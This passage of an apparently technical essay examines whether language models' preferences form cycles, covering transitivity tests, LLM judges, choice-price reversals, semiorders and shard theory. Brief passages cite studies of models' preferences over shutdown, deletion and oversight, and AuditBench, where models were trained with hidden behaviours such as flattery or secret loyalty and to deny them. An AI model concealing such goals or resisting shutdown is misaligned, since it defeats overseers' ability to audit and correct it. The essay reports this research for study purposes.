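Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues found that a single ranking fitted their choice sets almost three times as often as a mixture of rankings did. The groups used different tests, so the results don't conflict.

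The table shows the three tests applied to made-up choice probabilities. Chawla and colleagues used strong stochastic transitivity to test for a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues used the weak version.

| x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 60% | passes | fails | passes |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | passes | fails | fails |
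| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails | passes |

In the first row, the majority choices give the ranking x, y, z, so the model passes the weak test. It fails the strong test because it chooses x over z less than 70% of the time. A mixture can account for these choices, so both groups could be right about the same answers.

The model in the second row follows one ranking almost perfectly but still fails the test for a mixture. It chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time and z over x 5% of the time, which adds up to 2.03, just above the limit of 2. Wasson and colleagues worked with exact probabilities and allowed only for rounding, so even an excess this small would count as a failure. A model that follows one ranking decisively is always close to the limit. Some of the 47 sets that failed could come from such models, but the published counts don't show how far each set was from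 passing.

Chawla and colleagues asked which account better predicted the choices between pairs they had left out. A mixture can be the better predictor even if it fits imperfectly. Their mixture can never exceed the limit of 2, so if a model's real choices exceed it, the fitted mixture must be wrong about some of them.

Pooling answers from different prompts also favours mixtures. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers from four prompts and both presentation orders. Two of the prompts gave the model a role, which for the jokes was a professional comedian. If a model has one ranking as a comedian and another without the role, the pooled answers are a mixture even though each prompt produces only one ranking. Averaging had a similar effect in the moral study, where a mixture fitted 13 of 60 separate sets but four of five averages.

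Chawla and colleagues still found violations of strong transitivity when they analysed each prompt and order separately, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation. But that check concerned the failure of a single noisy ranking, and does not establish that each of the fitted orderings exists within one prompt. Some may occur only with a particular wording or order.

A researcher testing critical triples should therefore report how far the total for a cycle exceeds 2, not only whether it does. A total of 2.03 could come from slightly uneven errors, but a total of 2.7 with a majority for each choice could not.

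### Cycles in models that judge answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reported poor transitivity and a strong position bias in language models' preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave inconsistent verdicts on sets of three answers to the same request, using 805 requests from AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

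The researchers' main figures for inconsistent judgements are 4% to 8% of requests for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but these include many cases that are not cycles. The researchers treated a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted a case as inconsistent if, for example, the judge rated A and B as equal and B and C as equal but preferred A to C. Luce's semiorder allows such judgements, and anyone who ignores small differences can make them without ever choosing in a circle.

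The researchers also repeated the analysis without ties, so that only true cycles counted. They used four groups of three models, chosen by the models' overall performance on the benchmark.

| Models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
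| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The highest rate of true cycles is 2.9%, compared with 25% for coin flips. GPT-4-Turbo cycled most when the three models were close in quality. A judge with random errors would do the same, and a judge with a threshold might too, so this pattern does not distinguish between them.

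Position bias accounts for much of the inconsistency. In the group of close models, GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preferences in both orders for all three pairs on 217 requests, and only one of these requests produced a cycle. The other 22 cycles came from the 588 requests where at least one preference depended on position. Position affected GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 96% of requests. Averaging the two orders left many of its preferences near 50%, which explains why it had many ties and few cycles.

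Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and suggest that the judge uses hidden criteria that can produce cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. One cycle in 217 requests is weak evidence for this. But leaving out every request affected by position is a strict test, because it removes many of the close comparisons, and a judge with a threshold would have cycles involving close comparisons too.

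When GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before choosing, the number of requests with stable preferences rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Tak and colleagues found that models that reasoned in writing made more orderly choices overall in their tests. The results may differ because a gamble has an expected value to calculate, while there is no agreed formula for the quality of an open-ended answer. Even if written reasoning removes cycles between gambles, it may not remove them between draft replies.

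*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68%, for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to a group containing some inconsistency, so it can't be compared with the rates above. If a judge's preference between two answers changes with their order, the two count as equal. If the judge prefers A to B but rates C as equal to both, all three answers count as inconsistent, even though its choices don't form a cycle.

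Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. When they first removed the verdicts that caused inconsistencies, the smaller judges' inconsistency rate fell from 64% to 51%. At least some of a judge's inconsistency can therefore come from its training data, so a cycle need not reflect criteria the judge developed for itself.

Xu and colleagues picked their sets of three by the models' overall performance, and Yu and colleagues compared all the models' answers to each request. Neither study chose answers that traded one quality off against another. A weaker model's answer may be worse in every respect, which would leave no trade-off for a threshold rule to apply to.

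### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A 2026 experiment found a more systematic inconsistency in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each pair of gambles included a safer one with a modest prize and a riskier one with a large prize. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found this pattern in people in the early 1970s.

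The experiment used 28 such pairs and eight dominance checks, with three prompt formats, two levels of reasoning and ten answers to each question, for a total of 25,920 calls. If c is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble and q is the chance that the model prices the safer gamble higher, the rate of disagreement between choice and price is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q.

For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, its choices and prices disagree in 59% of comparisons. In the main prompt format, the average disagreement rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest.

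Those rates mean little by themselves, because a model that chose and priced at random would have a rate of 50%. Two other results show that the inconsistency is not just noise. First, the disagreements mostly went one way. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of comparisons, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. At the highest setting, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. Second, the difference between c and q, which is the smallest amount of disagreement the answers allow however they are paired, averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. Disagreement was also rare on the dominance checks, so the models could evidently compare the gambles when one was clearly better.

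A reversal between choice and price is not a preference cycle, because it involves only two gambles and two kinds of question. It can lead to a cycle if the researcher adds an amount of cash. Suppose a model prices the safer gamble at $7 and the riskier one at $9, but chooses the safer gamble over the riskier one. If its prices reflect what it would choose, it should take the riskier gamble over $8 in cash, and $8 over the safer gamble. These choices form a cycle:

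riskier gamble over $8, $8 over safer gamble, safer gamble over riskier gamble.

But the model may name too high a price for the riskier gamble. If it would take the $8 over either gamble, then it ranks the $8 first, the safer gamble second and the riskier gamble third, without a cycle. The experiment did not include choices between gambles and cash, so we can't tell whether the model has a preference cycle or just overprices the riskier gamble.

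The most likely explanation for the human result, which is also relevant to models, is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. The weight of each attribute would then depend on the kind of question. In a critical triple, however, every question is of the same kind, so a threshold cycle requires the criterion to change with the options. The pricing result therefore makes it more plausible that models use several criteria, but it does not make a threshold cycle much more likely.

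The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. The test on the models used new amounts, but its design is well known.

### Planned triples and switch points

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built cyclic triples on purpose, but to train models rather than to test them for predicted cycles. It started with sets of four answers rated on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. From each set, the researchers chose three answers so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. They labelled each pair according to the quality used to compare it, then used these labels to train preference models, which predict which of two answers a judge will prefer.

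One version of the experiment added a fourth answer that was better than the other three on every quality. The preference models first learned to pick that answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle among the other three, which raised it to 100%. One of the simpler models never learned the cycle. The researchers had put the cycles into the training labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would choose this way without such training. For a test of critical triples, the experiment is mainly useful as a way to create a model that is known to cycle, so that researchers could try the test on it.

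Buchanan and Foster also chose options by their attributes, but to test whether the chooser has a consistent ranking. They describe their test with an indifference curve, a line through all the portfolios that a chooser likes equally. If portfolio A lies above the curve through portfolio B, and portfolio C lies below it, a consistent chooser must prefer A to C. A critical triple is designed on the assumption that no such curves describe the chooser, who can prefer A to B and B to C when each difference is small, but prefer C to A when the two differences are combined.

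Building critical triples from a model's own values requires a stable switch point, which the model may not have. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) gave eight models trade-offs in six categories that concern AI systems directly, such as shutdown, deletion, oversight and limits on their capabilities. The scenarios varied in intensity, much as the calibration stage varies the chance of winning. Of the 48 combinations of model and category, 23 had a statistically significant relationship between intensity and choice, and 15 had a switch point within the range tested. Only five met Mikaelson's standard for coherent preferences, which required choices that adapted to the intensity or followed a threshold. Twenty-six combinations showed no detectable trade-off.

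These scenarios are unusual, and a model may have clearer preferences about everyday matters such as accuracy and helpfulness. But in 33 of the 48 combinations, a researcher using the same range of scenarios would have found no threshold to build a critical triple from.

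## What would a result show about the inside of a model?

Suppose a researcher finds a stable threshold, and the model then gives strong cycles on the critical triples and ordinary rankings on their controls. Anyone who concludes from this that several drives are competing inside the model is making three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
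| The model compares options attribute by attribute | Strong cycles on critical triples |
| The model uses more than one criterion | Strong cycles on critical triples only, which persist when the prize steps change |
| The model has separate drives that compete | The same cycles, plus a signal inside the model for each drive that a researcher can change separately |

### What choices alone can show

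A strong cycle is good evidence that the model does not score each option independently. The most natural alternative is that it compares options one attribute at a time, but a model that treats similar probabilities as equal and then scores both gambles would also produce a cycle.

A model can also compare gambles attribute by attribute and never cycle. If it gives each difference a fixed weight and adds the results, it makes the same choices as a model that scores each gamble separately, so we can't distinguish the two from their choices.

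*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested how well two simple rules predict language models' choices about drugs and policies. One rule adds up the differences on all attributes with equal weight, so it cannot produce a cycle. The other picks the option that is better on more attributes. It can produce a cycle, because x may beat y on two of three attributes, y may beat z on two, and z may beat x on two. The adding rule matched more of the choices, predicting 70% for drugs and 69% for policies, compared with 62% and 64% for the counting rule. A statistical model fitted to the choices did better than either rule, predicting 78% and 83%.

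A cycle alone is not enough to support the claim about several criteria, because a single criterion can produce a cycle. For example, a chooser that always takes the gamble more likely to pay more than the other cycles in the puzzle that Butler and Pogrebna used, and also on the worked critical triple. If the gambles are independent, x pays more than y whenever x wins, which happens 30% of the time. Gamble y pays more than x only if y wins and x loses, which happens 37% × 70%, or 25.9%, of the time. The table gives these figures for every pair.

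| Triple | x against y | y against z | x against z | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30.0% to 25.9% | 37.0% to 27.7% | 30.0% to 30.8% | cycle |
| Compressed | 30.0% to 23.8% | 34.0% to 25.1% | 30.0% to 26.6% | x, y, z |
| Stretched | 30.0% to 29.4% | 42.0% to 31.3% | 30.0% to 37.8% | cycle |
| Moved middle | 30.0% to 21.7% | 31.0% to 30.4% | 30.0% to 30.8% | cycle |

This chooser produces the predicted cycle with one criterion, but it also cycles on two of the three controls, where the semiorder predicts rankings. It only considers which prize is larger, so changing the size of the prize steps would not detect it. The rounding chooser passes the controls but can lose its cycle when the prize steps grow. A cycle that passes both tests is therefore good evidence that the model uses both the chance and the prize. A very steep smooth rule could also pass, but it too uses the chance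 and the prize.

When the model is choosing between draft replies, the researcher can try to change one criterion through the prompt. If an instruction to be especially careful about accuracy lowers the model's threshold from 10 points to 6, the cycle should move from the critical triple to the compressed control. The model's answers about which draft is more helpful should stay the same.

### Why competing drives need other evidence

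A model's choices cannot show that it has competing drives, because a program without drives can make the same choices. Cao and colleagues wrote their simulated semiorder chooser as one short formula. Such a formula can produce every predicted cycle, but it has no parts that compete.

One way to learn more is to ask the model how it chose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character's choices followed a weighted sum of five attributes, with random weights that never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the models reported the weight they gave each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Further training on accurate reports raised both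 correlations to about 0.75.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All the models learned to choose well, but the reports from those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model's account of its criteria can therefore be badly wrong even when its choices are orderly.

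Atkinson and colleagues also found that models can make similar choices in different ways. They built 32 pairs of models in which both members followed the same character's preferences closely, but only one reported them accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices. The contributions peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and at layer 49 in the others, a difference that the choices alone would not have revealed.

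To show that drives compete, a researcher would need to find a signal for each drive and change one signal without changing the other. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found and changed a signal for a single tendency, the willingness to take risks. They used 3,000 choices between gambles to estimate which gambles Gemma 2 9B favoured, and worked out which internal activity best predicted those preferences. This gave them a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that can be added to the model's activity or subtracted from it. Adding it made the model choose risky gambles more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They used the same method to shift the model's ratings of real-world risks, such as cheating on an exam.

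*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) studied how a language model chose between options when the points they offered conflicted with a stated pain or pleasure. The study located where the network represented the pain or pleasure and its intensity, and tested where interventions changed the choice. One interpretation in the paper is that the model combines the points and the pain or pleasure in one signal just before it answers. If so, both considerations contribute to a single decision, which does not amount to two competing drives.

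Nobody appears to have applied these methods to a predicted cycle. A test on draft replies would need one steering vector for accuracy and another for helpfulness. Weakening the accuracy signal should turn the cycle into the ranking x, y, z. Weakening the helpfulness signal should leave the choice of z over x unchanged but make the other two choices nearly random, because the differences in accuracy are too small to decide them.

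A simple program that reads two numbers would pass this test too. A drive should also influence what the model does in other situations. For example, strengthening the accuracy signal should make the model check more facts when it writes its own reply.

### Why a null result does not show a single goal

Plunkett and colleagues trained models that took five attributes into account for each character. The models combined these attributes in something close to a weighted sum, so they should cycle only by mistake, however well the researcher spaced the options. An orderly result is therefore evidence against a threshold rule in the range tested, but not against the use of several criteria.

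A model could also have separate drives that control its choices at different times for reasons unrelated to the options. One drive might control replies about medicine and another replies about travel. Since each triple stays within one topic, the model would give an ordinary ranking for every triple.

An orderly ranking also doesn't show that the model has a goal. Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings that predicted new choices very well, but in behavioural experiments these preferences failed to become incentives. So a model's stated preferences may have little to do with what it works towards, whether they form a ranking or a cycle.

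Wasson and colleagues instead argue that nobody should credit a model with weighing moral values if its moral choices do not fit a ranking. That is reasonable if weighing means ranking, but Tversky's employer would fail their test despite having a clear reason for every choice. A cycle that appears exactly where a threshold rule predicts it suggests that the model compares the values, though not in a way that yields a ranking.

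### A Bayesian example

How much a result should change a researcher's mind depends on how often models with and without the feature in question would pass the test. Suppose 500 of 1,000 models use several criteria. Most of these models combine the criteria in a weighted sum or have no stable threshold, so only 30% of the 500 pass the test for predicted cycles. Of the other 500, 5% pass for other reasons, such as rounding. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

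The test then produces 150 correct passes and 25 false alarms, so passing raises the probability that a model uses several criteria from 50% to 86% (150 of 175). Of the 825 models that fail, 350 use several criteria, so failing lowers the probability only to 42%.

The next table adds two cases. In the second row, only a tenth of models use several criteria. The last row concerns competing drives, and its false-alarm rate is higher because a model without such drives can still follow a threshold rule.

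| Claim | Before the test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several criteria | 50% | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Several criteria, rare | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Competing drives | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

With these rates, a successful test makes it likely that the model uses several criteria, but it barely changes the case for competing drives. Repeating the test on new gambles would not help much, since a model that passed by following a simple threshold rule would probably pass again.

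A failure is more informative about a narrower hypothesis. Suppose calibration has found a threshold that stays the same at every prize gap, and 90% of models that follow a semiorder would then pass. If the false alarm rate is still 5%, a failure lowers the probability that the model follows a semiorder from 50% to about 10%.

### The known-answer test

Researchers could measure the test's hit and false-alarm rates by running it on models whose choice rules they know. They would train some copies of a language model to follow a lexicographic semiorder and others to follow one utility function. Analysts who don't know which copies are which would then run the whole design and classify each copy.

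The training data would consist of choices by simulated choosers with different thresholds or exchange rates. Both groups should receive the same number of examples, and no gamble in the final test should appear in training. The researchers should pick exchange rates that make the two groups agree on as many ordinary pairs as possible, so that the analysts can't identify the rule from easy questions. Further groups could follow a smooth rule, a mixture of orderings or rounding, which are harder to distinguish from a semiorder.

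Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many models. If the analysts correctly classify 12 out of 12 utility models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 5% would take about 60 such models, all classified correctly.

No published study appears to have run this test or trained a language model on a lexicographic semiorder. Training a model on a utility function is clearly feasible. Plunkett and colleagues needed only 50 example choices per character, and the weights fitted to their models' choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to set its attitudes towards risk. For training on a semiorder, the closest work is Cao and colleagues' test of machine-learning methods on simulated choosers, which did not ask anyone to identify the rule.

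The blind part could follow *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent questioned each model without knowing its behaviour, then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool worked on the models' outputs, but tools for examining their internal activity did less well.

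The behaviour was also easier to detect in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on examples of it. A known-answer test for cycles should therefore use more than one training method, and the rates it measures might not apply to a model that developed a threshold during normal training. Researchers could still use the trained copies to study mechanisms by trying to find the known rule inside the network.

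### Cycles assembled from named criteria

Data can contain several criteria without establishing that a model has them, as a well-known dataset of cycles shows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it from rated answers in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, by a method that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later used. In their example, answer A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. The researchers labelled each of these as an overall preference, which produced the cycle.

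Ranked by honesty alone, these answers would be ordered C, A, B. The cycle exists only because the researchers switched to helpfulness for one pair, so it does not show that any single judge would choose this way. Unlike the switch in a critical triple, this one also doesn't follow a threshold.

The researchers built four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, and trained two kinds of preference model on them. Their General Preference Model predicted the labels with 100% accuracy on all four. Bradley–Terry models, which give each answer a single score, reached between 50% and 63%. A single score can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if the test covers whole cycles, the highest accuracy these models could reach is 67%. Three of their four results are close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues compare the results with random guessing.

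The General Preference Model can represent cycles because it gives each answer a vector, a list of numbers, and calculates preferences from pairs of vectors. In two dimensions, the score for A over B is

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

where (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the two vectors. A positive score means that the model prefers A. If three vectors of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next by a score of about 0.87, all the way around the circle. One fixed formula produces this cycle, and the network doesn't need a separate signal for honesty or helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different dimensions may capture different qualities, but accuracy on the cycles does not establish this.

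A later paper, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proves that with any fixed number of dimensions, the General Preference Model cannot represent some cycles together with an answer that beats every answer in the cycle. It therefore gives each answer an ordinary score in addition to its vector. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the General Preference Model to train a language model and keeps the preference dimensions separate instead of merging them into one score. Methods like these could help train the semiorder models for a known-answer test.

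### Cycles as evidence for shard theory

In shard theory, different contexts activate different values. A predicted cycle between draft replies could be a small example, with the size of the gap in accuracy between the replies as the context. If the cycle appeared only where the researcher predicted, the shard account would have passed a test that its main rival, a single utility function, failed.

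Critics can reply that the prediction comes from the semiorder and not from shard theory. Proponents describe shards as bidding for plans, but the theory does not specify how the bids combine. If each shard's bid for an option is a fixed number and the bids add up, every option has a single total and the model cannot cycle. The theory also allows for orderly choices, because shards may bargain with each other or one of them may gain control. Since shard theory fits both a cycle and a ranking, either result would give it little support.

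There is also no agreed procedure for finding a shard in a network. Some critics add that almost any behaviour, even a perfect utility maximiser's, can be divided into fragments afterwards. Proponents answer that a shard has to come from past rewards, so the theory rules out some explanations. But a cycle in a model's choices gives no information about the cycle's origin. Chawla and colleagues suggest another source of conflicting preferences, since language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values and from feedback by many annotators. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts" but make no claim about mechanisms. They also found several orderings even on factual questions.

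*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that shard theory is a collection of related claims that people should evaluate separately. A predicted cycle is relevant to the claim that context determines which influences are active. It does not test the claims about how rewards create values or whether a trained system pursues its reward.

Testing the link to rewards would require control over training. Researchers could reward copies of one model for accuracy in some tasks and helpfulness in others, without rewarding a choice between the two. They would vary the reward for each quality across copies and predict each copy's threshold from its training. Copies rewarded more for accuracy should switch to the more accurate draft at smaller gaps, and their cycles should appear in more closely spaced triples. If the cycles moved as predicted, and the internal signals for accuracy and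 helpfulness changed with them, the results would support shard theory much more strongly than a cycle in an ordinary model could.
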